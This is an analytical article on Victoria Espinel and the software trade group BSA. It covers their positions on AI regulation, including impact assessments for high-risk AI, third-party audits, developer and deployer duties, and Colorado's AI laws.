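# Victoria Espinel and BSA on AI Regulation and Risk Management

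## Victoria Espinel, BSA and the companies it represents

Victoria Espinel is an American lawyer who heads BSA, the Business Software Alliance. BSA is the Washington trade association for enterprise software companies, which sell to businesses and governments. Its members include Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and, since 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Espinel took over in 2013, after four years as the first White House official in charge of enforcing intellectual property rights.

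Espinel has been speaking to Congress about AI since 2017. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Espinel, 2023), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, she asked for a law requiring companies to find and reduce the risks of AI in decisions such as lending and hiring. BSA has also opposed AI bills, including California's SB 53, which puts safety duties on the developers of the largest models (BSA, 2025). Policy staff sign most of BSA's letters on particular bills, so those letters show the association's position but not necessarily Espinel's own words.

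### From trade negotiator to "copyright czar"

For most of her career, Espinel worked on copyrights, patents and trademarks. She earned law degrees at Georgetown and the London School of Economics, practised at two large firms, and in 2001 joined the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates the country's trade agreements. By 2005 she was its chief negotiator on intellectual property. According to a D.C. Bar speaker biography, she led talks with more than 70 countries. From 2007 to 2009 she taught law at George Mason University and advised the staff of several congressional committees.

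Her next job was Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, a post Congress created in the 2008 PRO-IP Act. The coordinator works in the White House budget office and writes the president's strategy against counterfeiting and piracy. The coordinator cannot direct investigations or prosecutions, so the post's power lies in getting federal agencies, foreign governments, and companies to act. President Obama nominated Espinel in September 2009, the Senate confirmed her unanimously that December, and she left in August 2013.

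Her first strategy, in June 2010, followed a call for public comments that drew more than 1,600 replies. In it, she asked federal, state and local police to coordinate better and trading partners to step up enforcement. She also encouraged companies to agree among themselves on how to deal with illegal file sharing and illegal online pharmacies. In 2011 she asked Congress for tougher laws, including wider wiretapping powers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, objected strongly, and in *U.S. IP Czar Proposes Limits on Civil Rights and Liberties* (2011) it blamed the proposals on the entertainment industry's "capture" of the administration.

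The agreements between companies caused her the most trouble. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, obtained emails that showed Espinel working with the film and music lobbies and internet providers on the copyright alert system, a scheme under which the providers would penalise customers for piracy. Wired reported on the emails in October 2011 and described a "cozy relationship" between the administration and those lobbies. CJR's *Obama's 'copyright czar' showed independence* (2013), the fullest review of her time in office, retells the episode but misdates the Wired story to 2010.

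She also had support well beyond Hollywood. The US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labour unions, both backed her work. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that often opposes the entertainment industry, praised her appointment. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt had feared at the start that the post would give Hollywood its "own representative in the White House", but he later wrote that she had contacted him several times and was "actually interested in opposing viewpoints". By the time she left, the film studios' association was complaining that the White House had done too little to cut off advertising money to pirate sites. CJR took all this as evidence of her independence, and disclosed that it had received money from the association.

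The emails are good evidence that people from government and industry negotiated the deal, which would bind millions of internet customers. They are weaker evidence that Espinel gave the studios what they wanted, and a later episode suggests otherwise. In 2012 she co-wrote the administration's reply to a petition against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have let courts cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. The reply criticised parts of the bill. BSA, which she would run from the following year, had at first supported the bill, and the security company Kaspersky Lab had quit BSA over that support.

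### Who pays for BSA

BSA began in 1988 as an anti-piracy organisation, and much of its income still comes from that work. BSA's *Form 990*, the annual return that tax-exempt bodies file with the US government, reports income of $29.3 million for the year to September 2024. Members' dues supplied $16.2 million (55%), and $10.2 million (about 35%) came from settlements with companies that BSA pursued for using its members' software without a licence.

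In the same year, BSA gathered about 14,500 tips from the public about possible unlicensed use, brought some 3,200 enforcement actions against companies, and had about 137,000 web pages with infringing material taken down. Its two highest-paid outside contractors, in Greece and Thailand, did enforcement work. On its *Membership* page, BSA promotes this work to prospective members as programmes that "drive sales revenue" to them. BSA paid Espinel $2.38 million, more than four times what its next best-paid executive received.

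BSA has a second business besides lobbying on AI, and the same companies benefit from both. They also run the association. According to BSA's *Global Membership* page, each global member gets a seat on the board, a vote on strategy and its name on BSA's policy filings. The footnote of company names in a BSA letter is therefore more or less a list of the companies that run BSA.

When Espinel testified in September 2023, BSA's 39 members did not include OpenAI or Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. BSA (2024) listed both as members in a footnote to its letter of 11 June 2024 to a California legislator about SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. BSA also gave Cohere's director of legal, Kosta Starostin, a place on its board.

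BSA (2024) made OpenAI's membership public on 3 July, three weeks after that letter. Espinel said the company "adds tremendous depth" to the association. Chon (2024), in the Semafor news article *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*, wrote more bluntly that OpenAI was looking for more influence in Washington.

OpenAI and Cohere are still members. Both are among the 44 companies BSA (2026) named in a letter of 10 July 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee. A month earlier, in a filing to European data protection regulators, BSA (2026) named the same companies plus Akamai and Cloudflare, which run internet infrastructure. BSA (2025) had announced five of the newer members together in November 2025, including the travel technology company Amadeus and the data backup company Veeam. Both 2026 lists include EY, better known as an accounting firm, but not Google, Meta, Amazon or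 Anthropic. Apart from Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, BSA's members mostly make business software that includes AI and do not compete to build the most capable models.

### What enterprise software companies want from AI law

A company like this usually buys or builds an AI model, turns it into a product and sells that product to a bank, a hospital or an employer, which then uses it on people the software company never meets. BSA therefore distinguishes between developers and deployers. Espinel defines a developer as a company that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer as a company that uses one, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. One company can be both, for instance when a software maker screens its own job applicants with AI.

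She justified separating the two by saying that they know different things. A developer can describe the data it used to train a system but generally cannot see what a customer does with the product. The customer knows how its staff use the system and who has complained about it. This reasoning is true but incomplete, and it is also convenient for BSA's members, since a law that follows the distinction closely leaves responsibility for a harmful use mostly with the customer.

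Espinel's 2023 proposal defines high-risk uses as those in which AI determines whether a person is eligible for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public accommodation, such as hotels. The new duties would not apply to other uses. Her examples of harmless everyday AI were systems that organise digital files, fill in common forms and suggest fonts for a document. BSA's members include Dropbox, which stores files, DocuSign, which handles forms, and Adobe, which sells fonts. Her distinction is reasonable, because these everyday uses are unlikely to deprive anyone of a home, but the proposal would also exempt a large part of what BSA's members sell.

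Some BSA members would be regulated. Workday, for example, sells personnel software, and employment is on the list. Espinel argued for a law on commercial as well as ethical grounds, saying that businesses "will only adopt AI-powered products and services that they trust" and that rules create trust. A company selling to cautious corporate buyers gains if it can show that it meets a legal standard, and gains more if it already follows that standard. BSA had spent a year working with its members on a framework for managing bias in AI, which it published in 2021, and Espinel told the senators that Congress could build on such tools.

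Members' interests diverge more over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators often define these by the computing power used to train them. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. OpenAI and Microsoft have an obvious stake in what such a law requires of developers. Most other members build on models that other companies have trained, so the law would affect them indirectly, through the price and choice of models.

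The same concern explains BSA's position on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. BSA (2026) argued in August that enterprise software companies use both open and proprietary models, and that restricting open models would raise costs and reduce competition. It conceded that people can misuse either kind. OpenAI makes most of its money from proprietary models, so BSA was speaking mainly for its members as buyers of models.

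### Copyright and AI training

Training an AI model involves copying enormous quantities of text, images and code, much of it under copyright. BSA wants legal exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works to analyse them by computer without asking each owner. In November 2025 it asked the Indian government to write one into the country's copyright law, according to an Indian Express report that appears on BSA's *News & Events* page. This contrasts with Espinel's earlier work protecting copyright. At the World Copyright Summit in 2011, as infojustice reported, she promised action against "rogue" websites and described how the government was seizing their domain names. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since one can punish people who distribute pirated films and still hold that analysing a film by computer should be legal. BSA's own interest has also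 been steady. Its members want their valuable software copyrights enforced, and they need other people's works as training data, which they want to use freely. But the film and music companies whose rights Espinel once worked to protect own much of what such an exception would open up. In its July 2026 letter, BSA supported a right for artists and public figures to stop unauthorised use of their name, likeness or voice. This would help a singer against an imitation but would not pay her for the recordings a model learned from.

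### The National AI Advisory Committee

Espinel has also advised the government directly on AI, as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Congress called for the committee in a 2020 law, to advise the president and the White House office that coordinates federal AI policy. In April 2022, the Commerce Department named her as one of its first 27 members, alongside academics, AI company executives and people from civil society groups. She chaired the committee's working group on international matters, according to the D.C. Bar biography.

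In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee urged the government to promote the AI Risk Management Framework at home and abroad. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had published the framework that January as a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. BSA was also recommending it to legislators. The committee had 27 members from such different backgrounds that the overlap is weak evidence that Espinel steered the committee. The overlap does suggest that BSA's preferred approach to managing risk was already close to the consensus in Washington when she testified to the Senate that September. In a footnote to her testimony, she mentioned her committee seat and added that she was testifying as BSA's chief executive.

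## Impact assessments and risk management for high-risk uses of AI

In June 2021, BSA published *Confronting Bias*, a framework for companies that build or use AI. It covers one kind of risk, that of systems that "systematically and unjustifiably yield less favorable, unfair, or harmful outcomes" for particular demographic groups. In a statement accompanying the release, carried by AIwire (2021), BSA also called on governments to require companies to carry out impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. Espinel made the same request the center of her 2023 testimony.

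### The 2021 framework, stage by stage

The manual has more than 50 "diagnostic statements", each an action for staff to take when designing, developing or deploying a system. At the start of design, before anyone collects data, the team writes down what problem the system should solve, what it will predict, who will use it and how people might misuse it. It then lists the groups that the system could affect, with the likely benefits and harms for each.

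A company also has to choose a measure of fairness. BSA, citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, counts at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and accepts that no system can meet them all at once. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second would repay a loan. A perfect predictor would approve exactly those people, so the groups would have different approval rates. To approve 70 from each, the lender would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would default. BSA leaves the choice of measure to the company, within the law, and asks it to record its reasons. This is sensible because the company knows its system best, but it also lets the company pick a measure that makes its product look good.

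When the team gathers training data, it records where the data came from, compares the data's demographic make-up with that of the people the system will serve, and checks whether the data reflects past discrimination. BSA gives the example of a British medical school that trained an admissions system on its own earlier decisions. Those decisions had disfavoured women and ethnic minorities whose credentials equalled those of other applicants, and the system repeated the pattern.

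During development, the team chooses which facts about a person the model will use. Leaving out race or sex doesn't prevent bias, because other facts can correlate with them. Whether a loan applicant owns a Mac or a PC may help predict repayment, but Mac ownership correlates closely with race. BSA would let a lender use income, even though it correlates with gender, because it is clearly relevant to repayment. It would rule out shoe size, which also correlates with gender but has no bearing on repayment. The team then measures the model's error rates for each group, and people who did not build the system review the results.

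Before deployment, the company determines who is responsible for the system's outputs, how staff would notice a failure and whether they could safely switch the system off. After deployment, it monitors the system for "drift", a growing gap between the training data and the cases the system handles in practice. BSA adds that people affected by consequential decisions should be able to appeal them.

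None of this requires a company to abandon a risky system. If a risk remains, the team records why it considered the risk acceptable. For high-risk systems, senior managers make the "go/no-go" decision.

### What Espinel asked Congress to require

Espinel (2023) wrote in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* that documents like BSA's own were "not enough". She asked Congress to require companies to set up risk management programs, assess their high-risk uses of AI every year and certify publicly that they had done both.

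Espinel described a risk management program with two elements. The first is a governance framework of policies, procedures and named staff for handling risk, so that everyone from engineers to the sales department knows what they have to do. The second is a process for impact assessments, in which staff identify a system's risks, estimate how much harm it could do and document the steps they took to reduce that harm. She preferred this approach to a fixed list of technical requirements because AI changes quickly and such a list can soon go out of date.

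Espinel suggested that companies build their programs on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (work out where and how a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure (test and track those risks), and manage (decide which risks to address first, and address them). She noted that the aims can conflict, since a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate, which may in turn make it less fair. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is too much, so a company can follow all four functions and still release a system that most people would consider unsafe.

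Espinel cited NIST's cybersecurity framework as a precedent for making this voluntary framework compulsory. The cybersecurity framework also began as a voluntary tool, but federal agencies have had to use it since 2017. Privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required impact assessments for activities such as selling personal data, and the European Union's data protection law required them for high-risk processing, so many companies would be adapting a procedure they already had. Espinel told the senators that many BSA members had "very extensive" risk management programs. A legal duty would presumably cost them less than it would cost companies starting from nothing.

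### The hospital algorithm

Espinel's most detailed example was an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed more care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher, and three colleagues showed in the journal Science in 2019 that the algorithm was biased. Espinel described it as a way to find patients in need of urgent care, but hospitals actually used it to select patients with complex illnesses for programmes that gave them extra attention from trained staff.

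The algorithm was meant to predict which patients would need the most care. Because need is hard to measure, its designers had it predict how much each patient would cost, which insurance records show. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to healthcare and the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

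BSA classes the use of healthcare costs to predict healthcare needs as an error of problem formulation. An impact assessment has the best chance of catching this error at the design stage, when staff have to state what the model predicts and which groups it might disadvantage. A doctor involved in the assessment might well point out that spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. BSA recommends bringing in outside experts or members of affected communities where a company's own staff lack such knowledge. But a team can complete that part of the form by writing "predicts healthcare needs, using costs" and still miss the error if nobody thinks to ask whether costs reflect needs.

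The later checks would have been less useful than they look. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing the accuracy of its cost predictions by race would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. Under BSA's framework, the independent reviewers compare test results with the specifications from the design stage, but here the mistake was in the specification itself. Monitoring for drift would not have helped either, because the error was there from the start, and patients were unlikely to appeal against a score they had never heard of.

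The example therefore supports Espinel's case for assessing such systems before anyone relies on them. It supports letting outsiders do some of the assessing at least as strongly, because outside researchers found the error when hospitals were already using the algorithm widely.

### The hearing and the case against new rules

Espinel's written testimony did not list public benefits among high-risk uses, but she told Senators Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján that decisions about them, including those made by governments, should also require an impact assessment. When Luján asked whether rules should be specific to each sector, she preferred to look at the use and whether it leads to a "consequential decision" in someone's life. Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearing, asked which transparency measures mattered most for consumers' trust, and she said that requiring impact assessments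 would increase transparency.

The other witnesses had different priorities. Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University wanted standards for the data and models behind high-risk systems. He also proposed a body to collect reports of AI failures and share the remedies, similar to the emergency response teams that track computer security flaws. That would address a weakness in Espinel's plan, under which one company could discover an error without its competitors ever hearing of it. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, focused on deepfakes and ways to show where a video or image came from. Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another technology trade group, was closest to Espinel on method but more cautious about legislation. He wanted Congress to identify gaps in existing law before passing anything new, and warned that regulators could not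 apply risk management rules effectively without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models.

Others opposed compulsory assessments more directly. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, criticised "mandatory, NEPA-style impact assessments", a reference to the environmental reviews that can hold up American construction projects for years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument most fully in a letter to the subcommittee. Some companies update their systems weekly or even daily, he wrote, so many assessments would be obsolete before anyone finished them. He added that requiring official approval would give opponents of AI several chances to block it. He preferred voluntary standards, backed by existing consumer protection law and the courts.

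Much of this criticism does not apply to Espinel's proposal, under which a company would assess its own system and could release it the same day without a regulator's approval. Thierer's point about speed is harder to dismiss, because a product may change many times after its yearly assessment. BSA's 2021 answer was to recheck a system whenever its performance falls below set levels. This works for problems that appear in the performance figures, but the hospital algorithm's bias did not appear there.

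Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, objected that fairness is too subjective to reduce to a fixed measure. In a statement for the hearing, she compared two imaginary shopping sites, one that recommends products based only on a customer's tastes and one that also considers price. Both work perfectly, but they treat rich and poor customers differently, and it isn't obvious which is fairer. Omaar wanted regulators to wait for harm and then ask whether the company had been negligent or had meant to cause it. She also thought it was a mistake to regulate high-risk decisions by AI more strictly than the same decisions by people.

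BSA agrees that fairness has no single definition, so the disagreement is about when a company should have to explain its choice. Omaar's approach would spare companies a lot of paperwork on systems that never harm anyone. But it depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows how the employer's software treated everyone else. An assessment written beforehand would also give a regulator evidence of whether the company had been negligent, so the two approaches could work together. Espinel's proposal has the most to offer in lending and hiring, which Omaar left out of her statement as beyond the subcommittee's remit.

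### Who checks the assessments

For people who want stricter rules, the problem with Espinel's proposal is that companies would assess their own systems. In a January 2022 filing, BSA described an impact assessment as a task for a company's "internal stakeholders". Under the 2021 framework, the staff who work on later stages read the assessment, as do senior managers if the system is high-risk. A developer should also give its customers enough documentation to do their own assessments. The public would see only a certificate. Espinel's answer to Hickenlooper therefore somewhat overstates her plan's transparency, because consumers could learn from the certificate that an assessment exists but not what it found.

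Challenging an assessment would be difficult too. Employees could raise concerns with executives, and BSA's framework would let a person contest a decision about a loan or a job. But Espinel did not include that right among the three duties she asked Congress to impose, and a person who won an appeal would get one decision corrected but might not learn that the system is biased. She also named no agency to enforce the law and no penalty for a poor assessment. A company that certified falsely might face action for deceiving consumers, but one that honestly recorded a serious risk, judged it acceptable and went ahead would have met all three requirements.

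The Biden administration had set a higher standard in a non-binding 2022 blueprint. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* called for independent evaluation and for plain-language impact assessments, made public whenever possible, that include the results of tests for disparities between groups. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, raised more basic problems in comments to NIST on a draft about AI bias. It said that affected people are excluded from discussions about what AI systems are for, and that market incentives favour untrustworthy AI. An internal assessment does little to change those incentives, because the managers who decide whether a risk is acceptable are also responsible for sales.

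If companies had to publish every assessment in full, staff who expect a hostile reader might write less frankly, and legitimate secrets could be exposed. A law could instead require companies to publish a summary with the test results and to give the full document to a regulator on request. That would keep most of Espinel's design and give someone outside the company a reason to read the assessment.

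### The dispute over third-party audits

Another option is to have an outside body check the company's work. BSA opposes making this compulsory and explained why in an August 2025 letter, signed by Meghan Pensyl, a director of policy, against California's SB 53. The version of the bill then before the legislature would have required large developers, from January 2030, to hire an auditor to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. BSA's other objections were to the bill's definitions and reporting rules.

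BSA argued that the auditing business was immature because companies had few established ways to pick a reputable auditor, and auditors had no comprehensive, uniform standards to apply. BSA contrasted this with accounting, where professional standards set out what auditors should check. It also argued that an auditor might need trade secrets, consumers' personal data or access to the AI system itself, which would create risks for intellectual property, privacy and security. The bill required auditors to pass on a summary of their findings but did not protect confidential information in it. BSA concluded that companies should use the NIST framework and internal impact assessments instead.

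The complaint about standards is accurate, but it also weakens the case for internal assessments. If nobody has settled how to judge whether a system is safe, a company's own staff don't know either, and they have more reason to be lenient. A market for audits is also unlikely to mature while few companies have to buy them. California's bill allowed more than four years for this, and it is unclear whether that was long enough.

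The confidentiality risks are real, but other industries already handle them. Financial auditors, whose profession BSA held up as a model, read companies' most sensitive records under strict duties of secrecy. BSA also suggested in 2021 that developers could give customers "a technical environment to perform an independent impact assessment". If a developer can safely arrange that for a bank, it can probably do so for an auditor. It was fair to criticize the bill for not protecting secrets in the auditor's summary, but legislators could have fixed that with an amendment.

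Fifteen months after the letter, one of BSA's members agreed to an outside audit. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement a voluntary September accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

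OpenAI accepted an auditor three years before California's bill would have required one. This is hard to reconcile with the view that audits are impractical because they endanger trade secrets and security too much. It fits better with BSA's narrower claim that a legal duty was premature, because a company that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose the firm and negotiate what the auditor sees. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

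Auditors share BSA's worry about standards. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor called for rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting firms that do the work properly. Both would profit from a larger market with high barriers to entry. Even so, their remedy of writing the missing standards follows more naturally from BSA's complaint than BSA's own remedy does.

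The accord would not have helped the hospital patients. It binds six companies that build or supply the most powerful AI, and its controls are meant to prevent problems such as models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Hospitals, banks and employers that use AI to make decisions about people have made no such promise. For those uses, Espinel's 2023 proposal would still leave each company as the only judge of its own assessment.

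## Dividing duties between developers and deployers in state laws and the EU AI Act

Employers and banks often buy their AI from another company, so a law that requires assessments has to specify which company assesses what. BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers*, a two-page paper from March 2023, argues that the law should give developers and deployers separate duties, because a duty protects people only if the company that owes it can carry it out. BSA notes that the two know different things about a system, a point Espinel later made to the Senate. It adds that a developer generally can't stop a customer from misusing the product, and that the customer can't redesign it.

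In BSA's version, the developer of a high-risk system records its intended purpose, known limitations, main risks, training data and the tests done before sale. The deployer records why it is using the system, what it tells the people affected, what risks it sees and how it monitors the results. Both lists apply only "as appropriate", and the deployer's monitoring only "if applicable".

The claims about information and control are broadly right, but the facts they describe partly depend on the law. A developer often doesn't know what happens after a sale because nobody has to tell it, but a law could require customers to report back.

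### A hiring tool that rejects good applicants

Suppose a software company sells an employer a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The company trained it on past hiring decisions by employers who tended to reject people with gaps in their work history, so the tool gives such people lower scores. The buyer sets a cut-off of 70, and its recruiters never read applications that score lower, so they miss qualified people who took two years off to care for a parent.

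The developer could have found the problem before the first sale, because it had the training data and could have scored pairs of applications that were identical except for the gap. It could then have retrained the tool or at least warned buyers. But only the employer knew about the cut-off and could say whether the job needed unbroken experience. It could have asked recruiters to read a random sample of low-scoring applications. BSA's division works well up to this point, because each company had a useful task that the other could not have done.

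This division of duties works less well once the tool is in use. One employer may reject a dozen good applicants with career gaps, too few to tell a pattern from bad luck. A developer with hundreds of customers could see the pattern if it had their results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, has sued Workday, a BSA member. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, he says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's AI-based hiring software. Workday says the case has no merit. If Mobley is right and those jobs were spread across many employers, each employer saw only a small part of the problem.

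BSA's 2023 paper lists monitoring after deployment as a duty only for deployers. In a letter to a Colorado Senate committee, BSA (2024) opposed a rule that would have required developers to warn their other customers and the attorney general after learning that a system had discriminated. It argued that one customer's discriminatory use doesn't make other uses discriminatory. This is true when the customer misused the tool, but in the example the tool itself is faulty, and every other buyer would want to know.

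### Retraining and cloud services

The two roles blur if the employer retrains the tool on its own personnel records. The developer's tests then no longer describe the system in use, and the employer knows only what it added. Colorado's first AI law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), dealt with this by counting anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer. An employer that retrained its tool heavily enough would have taken on a developer's duties. In its *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), BSA told a state task force that it wanted a clearer definition of such a modification.

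BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* also recognises a third role for "integrators", which build another company's model into their own product and may retrain it first. Many BSA members are integrators. They know what they changed but usually have little insight into how the model was first built or how customers will use the product. The paper doesn't list integrators' duties, so it leaves open who should look for a flaw that appears only when the original model and the retraining interact. In comments on a draft of the federal risk management framework, BSA said risk management is "a shared responsibility" in many instances, which fits this case better than separate lists of duties for each role.

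When a hiring tool is a cloud service, the developer runs it on its own servers, updates it and processes every application, so it could technically count how many people the tool rejects. The contract or privacy law usually prevents this. BSA compares developers and deployers to the "processors" and "controllers" of privacy law, where a processor handles personal data only as the controller instructs. That is a good reason for a software company not to browse its customers' job applications. But the developer of a hiring tool has decided how to score people, so it influences who gets the job, unlike a processor that merely stores applications. With the customer's permission, the developer could also compare rejection rates without reading anyone's application.

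BSA also objected that Colorado's reporting rule assumed a continuing relationship between developer and customer, "which may not be the case". This objection fits software sold once and installed on the buyer's own machines, but it is much weaker for subscription services, which many of BSA's members sell.

### Who pays when the tool discriminates

Employers have reason to worry about this division of duties, because applicants deal with them, not the software company. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, warns its members that they may be liable for AI tools "even where they have little control over their inputs and operations". It advises them to seek contracts in which developers agree to cover such losses. A large employer may be able to negotiate that, but a small firm buying a standard subscription probably can't.

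BSA replies that developers, too, should be liable for failing in their own duties. Its letter of 5 May, *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), recommends a "duty of care" like that of a doctor or driver, who must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A developer that knew about the career-gap problem and sold the tool without a warning would presumably have breached that duty.

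This answers part of the objection. But BSA also praised Colorado's first law for leaving enforcement to the attorney general and giving individuals no new right to sue. Under such a law, a rejected applicant could not sue the developer for breaching its duty of care. She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the employer is the obvious defendant.

### Colorado's first AI law

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It was the first US law to place broad duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Developers had to describe their systems publicly and give customers the information they needed for an impact assessment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Deployers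 had to run a risk management program, notify consumers, and assess their systems every year and within 90 days of a modification, HR Dive reported when Governor Jared Polis signed the bill.

This was close to what Espinel had requested from Congress eight months earlier, and BSA's April letter welcomed the main parts. The letter, signed by policy director Meghan Pensyl, also asked legislators to limit the definition of a consequential decision to whether a person gets something, excluding its cost or terms, but they kept cost and terms in the definition. Under BSA's wording, a bank that charged Black borrowers more than equally reliable white borrowers would have fallen outside the law as long as it approved the loans.

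When Colorado's AI bill passed, Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, said that it "rightly focuses on high-risk uses" but still didn't reflect companies' different roles. In BSA's *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024), he said he hoped rulemaking would fix this. Two weeks earlier, Pensyl's letter had asked for a law that would not need broad rulemaking. Culhane's *BSA's Meghan Pensyl on AI Legislation in CT and CO* (2024) reports that Pensyl told Politico the bill needed "a bit more work", especially on reporting discrimination to the attorney general.

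The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators kept trying to revise it. During a special session in August 2025, BSA opposed an amendment that it said would extend the rules "beyond AI to many types of technology". The legislature instead postponed the law to 30 June 2026. Wilson (2025), in *BSA Supports Colorado AI Legislation Implementation Delay*, quoted Pensyl as saying that the proposed deal "fell short" and that Colorado could now write clearer rules.

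### The replacement, SB26-189

Colorado legislators introduced the new rules, SB26-189, on 1 May 2026, less than two weeks before the session ended. Supporters said the governor's working group had spent six months and hundreds of hours on the bill, according to Reed Smith's *Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026).

Three days later, in BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), Albright said that the bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt contracts and make developers responsible for decisions "outside of their control". On the same day, however, the American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies, supported the bill's goals in its *AFC Letter of Support of SB26-189* (2026), while acknowledging that the bill might need refinement.

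BSA's complaint about scope is mostly unconvincing. Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The new law covers automated technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" such a decision, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. This wording may catch some older software that isn't AI, which supports BSA's point, but it excludes systems that don't process personal data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the whole regime narrower.

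Liability was the more serious dispute. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, but it sets out how courts divide fault when someone sues under existing discrimination law. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a proportional rule. If an applicant won $100,000 and the court found the developer 30% at fault, the developer would owe $30,000 and the employer $70,000. The applicant could not collect the full amount from either company. Developers can be liable only for uses they intended, documented or agreed to by contract, so a company that makes meeting-notes software should owe nothing if an employer used it to screen applicants.

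This is closer to BSA's own principle, that each company should be responsible for what it controls, than BSA's criticism suggests. Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) already provided for dividing fault when it was introduced. BSA's objection that the scheme is untested was stronger, since judges have little experience deciding how much of a rejection was due to the software and how much to the recruiter.

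Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the law also cancels contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination, so neither an employer nor a software company can pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. This is probably part of what BSA meant by disrupting contracts.

Legislators passed the bill on 9 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect. DLA Piper (2026) noted that the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law. It also moves away from impact assessments, the centre of Espinel's 2023 proposal. People affected by an adverse decision get an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and a right to ask for human review. In a letter of 5 May, BSA thanked legislators for removing reports to the attorney general and simplifying what developers must disclose. It also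 recommended a duty of care, which the 2024 law already had, but the letter did not mention impact assessments.

By July, BSA was supporting "the overarching goals of the Act" and trying to narrow it through the attorney general's rules. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), BSA asks that the maker of a general-purpose tool not count as a developer just because a customer uses the tool to make decisions about people. That is reasonable if the maker didn't intend such use. BSA also wants Colorado to read "materially influence" in line with California's privacy rules, which cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. This would exempt much more, because an employer could have a recruiter approve each of a hiring tool's rejections in a few seconds and then argue that a human had made the decision.

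The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and other consumer groups asked the attorney general on the same day to close loopholes in the law. The Colorado Department of Law published draft rules in August in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

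### How far the industry wrote the bills

Colorado's 2024 bill drew on Connecticut's SB 2, and BSA's letter urged Colorado to stay close to the Connecticut bill. BSA had helped shape Connecticut's approach as a member of the state working group that preceded SB 2. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Colorado senators that the working group had four industry representatives and none from unions or civil rights groups. It also said that key parts of the legislation matched a Workday model bill "almost verbatim".

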